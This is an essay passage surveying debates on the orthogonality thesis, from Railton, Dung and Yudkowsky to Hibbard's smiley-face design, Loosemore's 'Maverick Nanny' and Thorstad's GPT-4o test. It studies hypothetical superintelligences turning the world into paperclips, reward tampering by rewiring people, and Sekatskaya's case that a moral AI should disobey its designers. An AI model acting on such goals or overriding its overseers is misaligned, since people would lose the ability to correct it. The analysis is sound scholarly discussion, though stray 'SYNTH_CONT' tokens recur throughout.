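The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect intelligence and good conduct to go together. According to Dung, who quotes him, Railton (2020) suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically depend on each other. If so, developers couldn't easily remove a capable system's ethical sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence, but he doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

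If he is right, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake may need a blind spot after all, which would count against the claim that building an agent with such a goal involves no extra difficulty.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, yet have no interest in doing what it recommends. To refute the thesis, he says, a critic would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

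That is a fair test, and Railton comes closer to meeting it than Dung allows. Someone who responds to suffering does more than answer questions about it correctly. But Railton's evidence comes from human beings, who learn about the world and about other people's feelings together as children. Dung thinks current AI is evidence for the opposite view, because developers can train a system to pursue more or less any reward successfully, including a score in a video game. He leaves open whether this would still be true of a system that had to master a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

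He also has to explain why a superintelligence would keep its final goal when people so often seem to change theirs. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food on principle. He does better with his other suggestion, that training fixes an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, and that this may not be true of people.

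Internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate those who make them, may not supply the missing motive. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Even among internalists, many hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser may be neither.

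Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism would not protect anyone. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and have no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They think she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, much as an atheist might explain which acts are sins without believing in sin. They could say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

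A critic might answer that a machine that can't make a sincere moral judgement lacks something people have, so it isn't better than people at everything. But according to internalism, it lacks the motive. If superintelligence is defined to include caring about what is right, then every superintelligence will be moral, but a machine that didn't meet this definition could still outwit everyone.

### Moral truths and mathematical truths

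A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely, defends the objection by comparing ethics to mathematics. To take over the world, a machine would have to learn a lot of mathematics, as well as facts about what is possible and impossible. If it can discover such truths, which nobody can observe, it should be able to discover moral truths too. Planning is only one part of general reasoning, and it would be odd for a mind to reason brilliantly about every subject except ethics.

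The contributor accepts that one can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but argues that one can also imagine a brilliant mind that rejects the theory of evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do so. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet they have still worked out that ignoring pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. The contributor gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

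One commenter replies by comparing the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web. Reasoning moves a mind along the strands towards beliefs that fit together, but many different sets of beliefs fit together equally well, and nothing marks out the true one. False moral views often don't lead to contradiction, as false mathematical views may, so a mind that began in the wrong part of the web could reason perfectly and never reach the truth. A moral realist can accept this reply, because there could be a moral truth even if intelligence isn't enough to find it.

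Another commenter points out that Parfit's man already knows how much Tuesday will hurt and that the names of the days are arbitrary. He isn't missing any fact that more intelligence would give him, so assuming that it would cure him assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

The contributor answers that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as tidy up existing beliefs. That may be so, but the comparison with mathematics doesn't show that reasoning will reveal moral truths. Like the machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5, a paperclip maximiser has a goal that gives it a reason to correct mathematical errors, but not moral ones.

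A third commenter thinks the disagreement is about how likely such a machine is, because both sides seem to agree that it could exist. The commenter also doubts that intelligence would help much with this question. People may come to oppose slavery when they learn to imagine a slave's life, but it is hard to think of anyone who would need to learn more before objecting to turning everyone into paperclips.

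### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1997 Yudkowsky, who now thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, believed that it would be moral. He reconstructs his old reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, though he warns that his memory may be unreliable. He thought that either life has some meaning that nobody knows, or every outcome is equally worthless.

One can write his argument as a formula. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, V(a) the value of an action a if it does, and c the value of every outcome if it doesn't. The expected utility of the action is then

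EU(a) = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × c.

The second part is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. Yudkowsky concluded that one should always act as if life has meaning. People had failed for thousands of years to agree on what it is, so he wanted to build a superintelligence that could work it out.

If anyone objected that this machine would wipe out humanity, his answer was that either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine is not wrong.

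The algebra is correct, but Yudkowsky overlooked the possibility that there is a right thing to do and the machine does something else. He also overlooked that people would still want to live if life had no objective meaning. He later traced his mistake to an assumption he hadn't noticed. He had thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that works out what it should do, and had assumed that whatever could move every possible mind this way would be what humans call right. He adds that he was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but never looked as hard for them in his own.

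No single argument changed his mind, at least at first. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he recalls that by 2000 he had begun to study how to put a morality into an AI, as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. Having the plan made it easier to doubt his old theory, and he admitted a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent. In 2002 he still thought his original strategy might have worked, and only later gave it up completely. He regrets changing his mind so gradually, because after each small concession he patched up the old strategy when he should have started again.

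His reversal shows how easily someone who has thought hard about AI can assume that a mind will do what it knows is right. It is not evidence for the orthogonality thesis, since people also change their minds in the other direction.

### A morality its creators did not choose

Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, points out that if every superintelligence inevitably arrives at the true morality, its creators can do nothing to prevent this, so they couldn't make it maximise paperclips or obey them. Many people would be relieved if the orthogonality thesis turned out to be false, because they expect that clever machines would then be good, but they may not have considered this loss of control.

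In the discussion below Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky argues that this would be strange, because it would have to be mysteriously impossible to build a planner that chooses among predicted results by any criterion except one. Wei Dai replies that it sounds less strange if the only practical ways to build a superintelligence, such as evolving one or copying the brains of very clever people, happen to limit which goals it can have. He also wonders who the thesis's defenders are arguing with, because he knows of no AI researchers who deny that arbitrary goals are possible in theory.

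Others observe that people who expect a superintelligence to be moral often accept Armstrong's conclusion. Such people don't want to control the machine, because they think whatever it does will be right. Armstrong says he aims his argument at philosophers who expect the machine to be both moral and controllable. Another worry is that the machine might destroy the Earth before it discovers the true morality. One commenter suggests that a paperclip maximiser could stop improving itself just before it became intelligent enough to be converted, but another replies that it would have to know where that point was.

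Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. If their instructions conflicted with those values, it would have a duty to disobey. But she says that recognising a duty doesn't force anyone to fulfil it. If she is right, even a machine that had discovered the true morality might not act on it.

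A machine's creators might not like the moral truths it discovered. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which only the total amount of pleasure turns out to matter morally. A moral machine would then have reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best use of matter by that measure, so the machine would replace them.

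Bostrom proposed a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and use the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to create pleasure. People could impose this compromise only on a machine whose goal they could choose. A machine that inevitably followed the true morality would spare the Milky Way only if that morality permitted it, and its creators might find the result as senseless as making paperclips.

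## Human beings: intelligence, evolution and moral conduct

People who argue about what a superintelligence would want often turn to human beings, the only general intelligence that anyone has studied at length. Müller and Cannon think human beings count against the orthogonality thesis, because people reconsider their goals. Defenders of the thesis reply that natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

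### Why people want sugar and sex rather than descendants

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. In animals, it favoured drives towards things that usually went with having descendants, such as sweet food, sex and the safety of one's infants, rather than a desire for descendants itself. To pursue that goal, an animal would have to foresee the effects of its actions over many years, and until recently no animal could even form the idea.

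In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from Donald T. Campbell. They stand in for natural selection by eliminating bad choices before those choices kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Selectors that evolved later tend to act further in advance. A person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain of stepping into it and walk round it.

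These drives are only proxies for having descendants, and they can fail, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen points out that natural selection weeds out organisms that make such mistakes systematically, but this takes generations, and the environment may change faster than that. When human drives evolved, people who wanted sex generally had children. Modern contraception separated the two within a lifetime, and people went on wanting sex. Even a biology teacher who understands natural selection can choose to take the pill, because knowing what selection favoured gives her no reason to want it.

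People who worry about AI see a parallel between evolution and training. Developers adjust a system until it scores well, much as selection shaped animals to leave descendants. The system may therefore come to want things that merely coincided with a high score during training. It might keep wanting them when they no longer do, even if it understands exactly what the developers were trying to achieve.

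### Is evolution anything like a developer?

The parallel between human evolution and the training of machines requires only a process that selects minds by some measure, and minds that end up wanting something else. It doesn't require evolution to be an agent. Evolution has no judgement and never wanted anything, so a woman who takes the contraceptive pill is not disobeying anybody. This is a good objection to the claim that humans rebelled against their creator and that machines will do the same. It also means we can't learn from human evolution how an intelligent creature responds when it learns its maker's wishes.

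A more damaging objection is that developers can inspect and correct what they make. Natural selection acts on genes, according to how whole lives turn out, and the genes only build a brain, which then learns for itself. Developers adjust the network itself and can test it in situations they choose. If someone had been managing human evolution to produce descendants, they could have tested contraception early, seen the problem, and bred from the people who most wanted children.

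Selection also couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so further training could in principle attach a motive to a concept the model already has. These differences make human evolution a poor basis for predicting how far a trained system's goals will stray. Those goals could still stray, because developers can correct only the faults they notice and, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, still can't see much of what happens inside a model.

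Critics also point out that humans still have many children, and that a population of more than eight billion is hardly a sign that selection failed. Nor does intelligence always deter people from having children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* (2017) compared the military test scores of men born in Sweden between 1951 and 1967 with the number of children they had, and found an overall positive relationship.

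Most people who want children want to bring them up and love them, and their genes spread as a result. A man whose final goal was to have descendants would donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, and would see no point in adopting. Very few men behave like this. As long as raising children and spreading genes went together, nobody could have told from people's behaviour which one they wanted. Contraception and adoption make the difference visible. Developers face the same difficulty if they only watch a system in conditions where the intended goal and a proxy for it lead to the same behaviour.

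Natural selection may eventually bring what people want closer to what spreads their genes. If a strong desire for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants in a world with contraception, and the desire will spread. But even then people would want children rather than the survival of their genes.

The evolution argument is therefore good evidence that a general intelligence can understand the measure that shaped it and not care about it. Billions of people are in that position, or could be if they learned some basic biology. The argument is much weaker evidence that AI systems are likely to turn out this way, because humans are a single example, produced by a process that differs from training in ways that matter.

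### Do ethics professors behave better?

Miles's viewers expected a cleverer machine to be better at ethics and then to act on its conclusions. Researchers can examine the second step in people by studying professional ethicists.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, brought together 18 measures comparing the behaviour of philosophers who specialise in ethics with that of other academics, mostly other philosophers. Some came from a survey answered by 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. To measure behaviour directly, the researchers counted the cups left behind after conference sessions, looked up voting records, and sent professors more than 3,000 emails that appeared to come from students.

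| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The ethicists did worse on one measure. Among relatively obscure philosophy books that were off the shelves of leading academic libraries, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other books. The result for charity depended on the comparison group. The remaining 15 measures showed no statistically significant difference.

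Each measure could have missed a small difference, so Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of them, which gave 8,477 observations of ethicists and 9,568 of other philosophers. The ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 20.8 per cent of the time and the others 21.1 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.004. Ethicists also did not live up to their own stated views more closely. The correlation between professors' attitudes and their behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other fields.

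Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) reports that Schwitzgebel finds such results upsetting. He uses the term "cheeseburger ethics", after an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes to the cafeteria for a burger.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents its findings as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has great power over people's moral lives. However, stacking cups and answering emails are a small part of morality, and the researchers chose their measures partly because they were easy to count. They admit that they never checked whether ethicists speak more gently to their children. Perhaps people who worry about their own behaviour are drawn to ethics, and would have behaved worse without it. The comparison concerns practice in moral reasoning and provides very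 little evidence about intelligence, because all the groups consisted of professors.

Ethicists seem to care about morality about as much as their colleagues do, unlike Dung's imaginary professor, who has no inclination to follow her own advice. But their extra skill at working out what is right apparently doesn't lead them to behave better, at least in the ways anyone has measured.

### Do cleverer people behave better?

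The evidence gives little support to the common portrayal of the psychopath in films and novels as a criminal mastermind. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, deceitfulness and lack of empathy. An earlier version of the analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, conduct problems*, gives the same figure, based on 105 correlations and 27,094 participants.

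A correlation of −0.07 is tiny. If both traits followed a bell curve, someone of above-average intelligence would have about a 48 per cent chance of being above average in psychopathy, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated.

The overall figure also combines opposite tendencies. More intelligent people scored lower on the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness, but higher on the interpersonal side, which includes superficial charm and manipulation. This is roughly what one would expect if intelligence helps people manipulate others. An overall effect this small gives little support to Railton's appeal to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, though he may have meant narrower deficits than low general intelligence.

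The evidence on generosity is more encouraging. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, studied 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men, who had taken an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service at about 18. They used official records to find out whether these people later gave to charity, voted in the 2009 European election, or had an environmentally friendly car. They also compared twins within 5,890 pairs to allow for many of the effects of family and genes.

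The table gives the increase in the probability of each behaviour for every standard deviation of intelligence, which is about 15 IQ points.

| | All participants | Comparing twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases. Overall turnout in that election was 45.5 per cent, so a 30 per cent increase would raise an average person's chance of voting to about 59 per cent. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives almost the same whole-sample figures for the version published in a journal.

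The smaller effects among twins suggest that much of the link between intelligence and charity or voting comes from people's backgrounds. The remaining link is still substantial, and income, education and family situation explain little of it. Other research is less consistent. Elinder and Erixson list laboratory experiments with money-sharing games, in which more intelligent people were sometimes less generous, sometimes more generous and sometimes no different. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people about their charitable behaviour and found correlations with IQ of 0.01 for money donated and −0.06 for hours volunteered. They note, however, that most studies find a positive link between intelligence and giving.

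Among other explanations for why cleverer people might give more, *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* suggests that they are more aware of the long-term benefits of a good reputation and can more easily replace what they give away. On that account, intelligence makes people better at getting the good opinion of others, which they already wanted. A machine that had no use for anyone's good opinion would not have this reason to be generous. Reputation may not be the full explanation, because in a group of about 600 people for whom Elinder and Erixson had survey answers, the more intelligent also described themselves as more altruistic.

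### What one species can tell us about other minds

Even if the link between intelligence and generosity were much stronger, we could infer little from it about machines of a different design, because these studies compare people who differ in intelligence but have much the same drives. The studies can suggest how extra intelligence affects someone who already cares about other people and what they think. Researchers would have to vary the drives as well to find out how it affects a mind that doesn't.

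The Swedish participants also grew up in a society that praises charity and voting. In a society that admired cattle raids, the most intelligent men might well have stolen the most cattle. The correlation could be just as strong there if intelligence helps people do whatever those around them reward.

The forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* raises a similar doubt about a meta-study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The writer notes that the players were all human, and that the result has no implications for intelligent aliens without human motivations.

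The human data are more relevant to a system that has something like human motives and learns from a society like Sweden's. They give a modest reason to hope that such a system would behave somewhat better if it were more intelligent, but no reason to think that every intelligent system must have such motives.

### Intelligence that evolved with values

Heylighen thinks a mind that could have any goal at all is unrealistic. He argues that predicting and valuing are inseparable in animals. A foul smell, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make you ill. Similarly, an animal's vision concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest of its surroundings.

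Animals need such filters because no mind can consider everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, and Heylighen assumes a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. In ordinary life there is no limit to what might happen next. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter without first examining all of them. According to Heylighen, organisms cope because their many evolved values direct their attention to what is relevant.

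He thinks a machine devoted to one goal would have no such help. If a paperclip maximiser tried to remove every obstacle, it would have to think of hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and countless other things. It would also have to consider how its solutions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would create more rust.

This is a good objection to any design that tries to evaluate every possible outcome, as AIXI does. It is less convincing against agents with a single goal, and chess is an awkward example for it. AlphaZero's only goal is to win, and it plays superbly without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because it learned in training which moves deserve attention. A capable paperclip maker could likewise learn to track the price of steel and ignore birdsong. Nothing in the frame problem requires it to care about people. It also wouldn't need a complete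 list of obstacles, since people have built bridges and won wars without one.

Heylighen has a better argument for having many values. Hungry people eat without restraint, and when they are less hungry they remember that they want to lose weight. He regards this inconsistency as useful because competing concerns keep any one of them from being taken to extremes. A mind built this way would be less likely to turn the world into paperclips, and might also adapt better to surprises. But this argument only supports giving machines several values, not any particular ones, since a person's competing values could be money, revenge and fame.

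Trained networks gave reason to doubt the no-extra-difficulty claim, and his evolutionary account strengthens that doubt because it describes minds whose knowledge and values developed together.

### Selection for intelligence itself

Heylighen also attributes the human love of power to natural selection, which made organisms compete for resources and often favored those that wanted to dominate. Developers and users instead select AI systems for being useful, so he expects these systems to be submissive, even slavishly so. Some admirers of the philosopher Nick Land also reason from selection, but they reach a far less reassuring conclusion.

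Some people accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but doubt that it would survive competition. Its goal depends on the concept of a paperclip, which comes from everyday human life. As the machine's understanding of physics deepens, it has to keep working out what the concept refers to and protect the goal from changing. A rival that wanted only to become more intelligent and more powerful would not have to do this work, and would eventually win. On their view, abilities that began as means to other ends become ends in themselves, and intelligence is the most likely to do so because it improves all the others.

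Human curiosity probably evolved because finding things out was useful, and people now build telescopes to study the early universe even though this doesn't help them find food. But they still like sugar and sex, so intelligence has added to their inherited drives without replacing them.

A paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence too, as a means to more paperclips. Its only disadvantage would then be the effort of keeping track of its goal, and how much that matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two groups of machines start out equal in size, and in each round this effort leaves one group 5 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. After 50 rounds, that group would be about 8 per cent as large as its rival.

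There may never be 50 rounds, because one machine could gain a decisive lead early on and stop every rival from developing. Its goal would then face no further selection, however inefficient that goal was. Land's admirers answer that such a machine would still need enormous intelligence to repair itself, supervise its descendants and watch for new threats. That is surely true, but a machine can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, and with no competitors left, wanting something else would not put it at a disadvantage.

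It is also unclear whether competition favours intelligence in particular. Ants are very successful without being very clever. If small, simple programs could copy themselves quickly and with few resources, they might outcompete a few highly intelligent machines.

Even if the argument is right, it wouldn't help Miles's viewers. Those who make it don't expect the winners to be friendly, and think a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive. Such a superintelligence would have replaced one pointless goal with another, using the resources of the stars to become cleverer.

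## The smiling faces: does understanding the creators' intention produce obedience to it?

If neither intelligence nor competition will make a machine care about people, its creators have to make it care. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed making machines love people. He preferred this to controlling them with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

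Hibbard proposed that engineers begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines learned into more complex ones as innate values, so that human happiness rewards the complex machines and unhappiness punishes them. He saw some of the dangers himself, including that rewarding a machine for raising average happiness might encourage it to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and gives her attention where it is needed.

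In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling human faces would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence whose values were defined by that network might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys. The developers would have had no warning, because while the machine was weak it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

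Hibbard saw a draft in 2006 and was indignant. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

There is no contradiction if one part of the machine recognises happiness and another makes plans. In the 2001 design, the part that recognises happiness learns first, inside a simple machine, and the engineers then fix it in place. The part that makes plans can go on improving, so a brilliant planner could end up with goals set by a crude recogniser. Hibbard gave a better answer to this in an email of 5 June 2006, writing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

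### Telling pictures apart and sorting them

In his reply, *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky agrees that any computer can tell a smiley from a face, since the two pictures consist of different pixels. But the pictures don't determine whether both belong in the category "smile". Someone classifying artworks, for example, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

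Many concepts can fit the same labelled pictures, and which of them a network learns depends on how it learns. Take black-and-white pictures two pixels wide and two pixels high. There are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A concept sorts each picture into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If someone labels ten of the pictures, the other six could each go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts still agree with every label. Yudkowsky's own example is a picture 256 pixels on each side. There are 2 to the power of 65,536 such pictures, and nobody could label more than a tiny fraction of them.

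Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old story that he could never trace and that may not be true. The US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. At the Pentagon it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. People call this result foolish only because they know what the programmers wanted.

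On 15 June Hibbard answered that people mostly agree about how to classify things, and almost unanimously agree that a tiny smiley is not a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already revised his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, which deals with the worry about a crude recogniser that never improves. But Hibbard concedes a good deal by making the result depend on a reward. The machine now adopts human categories for the sake of that reward, and its intelligence only helps it find out what they are.

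Yudkowsky thought that rewarding agreement would cause the same problem. The machine might mass-produce whatever it classes as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" He also argued that even a perfect concept of a smile would not help, because a powerful machine could fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make endless copies. In that case the machine would fail without misunderstanding anything, because its creators wanted people to be happy but rewarded it for a sign of happiness.

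Hibbard eventually found a similar fault in his own plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the machine would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smileys, but said that his own admission made the argument moot. The fault he admitted is more serious than the one Yudkowsky described, because a better recogniser would not remove it.

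### Loosemore's charge of infallibility

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, took up Hibbard's side. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks the smiley story along with several like it. The title refers to a suggestion by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. One can set out Loosemore's argument like this:

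1. Only a superintelligent machine could force such a plan on everyone.
2. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it has to cut its calculations short.
3. Its programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error, and the evidence that they are right is overwhelming.
4. If it goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt.
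5. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible contains a contradiction too serious for it to be superintelligent.
6. So no machine could be both able and willing to carry out the plan.

Loosemore uses the term "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" for the attitude of treating one's conclusions as beyond doubt. He thinks people who tell these stories assume, without noticing, that the machine has this attitude. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that a machine that ignored such strong evidence about the drip would probably have been ignoring evidence all its life, and so could hardly have become superintelligent. He expects a machine with this flaw to notice it and redesign itself.

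This is a good argument against a machine that won't correct its beliefs. A machine that refused to hear that it had the wrong dose of dopamine would soon run into difficulties. But the argument only works against the plan if the plan is an error of reasoning, and it may not be. A commenter on the longer version asks readers to call the goal in the machine's code B001. The programmers meant B001 to be benevolence, but they are not superintelligent and got it slightly wrong. The machine may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence and still be right that drips would maximise it. It can doubt its reasoning and check it a thousand times. From the programmers' protests it learns what they want, which has no bearing on what maximises B001.

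Loosemore answered that the commenter was reciting the story his paper had refuted, and that by "benevolence" he had meant the ordinary human kind. Another reader then accused him of equivocation. The machine's behaviour is evidence about the goal in its code, not evidence that it considers forced drips benevolent in the ordinary sense. The readers are right. A machine can pursue B001 while knowing that people dislike it, without holding contradictory beliefs. Its programmers' error is in the goal they gave it.

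Loosemore does better when he suggests adding checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He notes that Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why the machine wouldn't check with them first. Requiring a machine to get permission before every action is different from telling it to maximise approval, and only the second gives it a reason to tamper with the people who approve.

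The programmers would still have to specify what counts as permission, including whether a tired engineer's answer to a misleading question is enough. If they manage it, the machine drops the drip plan because somebody built it to leave the final decision to its programmers. Loosemore's opponents never denied that such a machine could exist. They say that people have to build it that way, and that doing so is hard.

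### Knowing what someone meant

The standard reply to Loosemore uses a story about a genie. A man wishes for his values to be fulfilled and finds himself sitting in ashes. He concludes that the disaster can't have happened, because a superintelligent genie would be able to understand and help him, and nobody made this one hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood him perfectly but had no interest in what he meant.

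In the planner's formula, knowing the creators' intention improves the predictions, P, but the intention affects the machine's goals only if the utilities, U, refer to it.

Suppose a machine can either make a trillion tiny smileys or improve the lives of a million people, who will then smile. It is 99 per cent sure that its creators would hate the smileys and 95 per cent sure that they would approve of the other plan. If U counts everything the recogniser classes as a smile, the smileys score a trillion and the other plan scores a million. The creators' disapproval then matters to the machine only because they might interfere. If U is instead 1 when the creators would approve of the outcome and 0 when they wouldn't, the smileys score 0.01 and the other plan scores 0.95. The machine's beliefs are the same in both cases, but it chooses the smileys under the first U and the other plan under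 the second.

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky argues that if people want an AI to do its own moral reasoning, they have to define the framework for it, and that the AI won't get one from an accurate model of reality and excellent planning.

Defenders of the genie story argue that telling a superintelligence to make paperclips in the way people mean is not an easy solution, even if it is bound to know what they mean. The programmers have to write the instruction at the beginning, when the machine is too simple to understand it. They would therefore have to define in code what it is for a person to mean something, which may be as hard as defining human values.

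The programmers also can't tell the machine to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work out what they are. That instruction must be written in code too, and if the code describes the right values slightly wrongly, the machine will adopt something else. By the time a superintelligence could tell the programmers exactly what they should have written, it would already have a different goal and no reason to give it up.

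### Which comes first, the goal or the understanding?

The reply about timing depends on an assumption about how people will build the machine. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, have in mind an AI whose goals are given by a utility function that assigns values to states of affairs. Somebody has to specify that function before the machine gains its deeper understanding.

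Loosemore doubts that anyone will reach general intelligence with this kind of design, in which explicit logical statements represent both the world and the machine's goals. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's motives come out of the same process as its thoughts. No single line of code contains the goal, and everything the machine knows about people can weigh against a terrible plan. Loosemore notes that no logical machine has reached human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion people, whom he considers swarm relaxation systems, already have it.

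This largely explains why the two sides misunderstand each other. Yudkowsky and the defenders of the genie story assume that the machine's goal is set before it understands anything, so later understanding can only serve that goal. Loosemore, and Hibbard after 2004, assume that a machine works out what to want partly by coming to understand people. Each side has a reasonable view of the machine it has in mind but tends to find the other's claims absurd. Yudkowsky was also criticising the design Hibbard published in 2001, in which the recogniser was to be hard-wired.

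If Loosemore is right about how minds will work, his argument doesn't depend on the charge of infallibility. People would be safer because the machine's knowledge of them had helped shape its motives. But a swarm design doesn't guarantee this, since his seven billion examples of such a design include torturers.

### What language models changed

Language models gain much of their understanding before developers train them to carry out tasks, because they first learn to predict human writing. Developers can then give them instructions in English without defining "meaning" in code. The objection about timing is therefore much weaker for systems built this way.

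Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this development to argue that badly specified goals are less dangerous than people think. He discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad agrees that this could happen if engineers had to write the goal into the machine as a simple formula. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand morality and instructions so poorly that it would need its goals in that form. He credits Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini with stressing in 2023 that language models show consistently high moral understanding, and are therefore much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people specify goals.

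Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives, a goal Thorstad had not given it. The model interpreted his instruction as a person would, as Hibbard and Loosemore had expected a clever machine to do.

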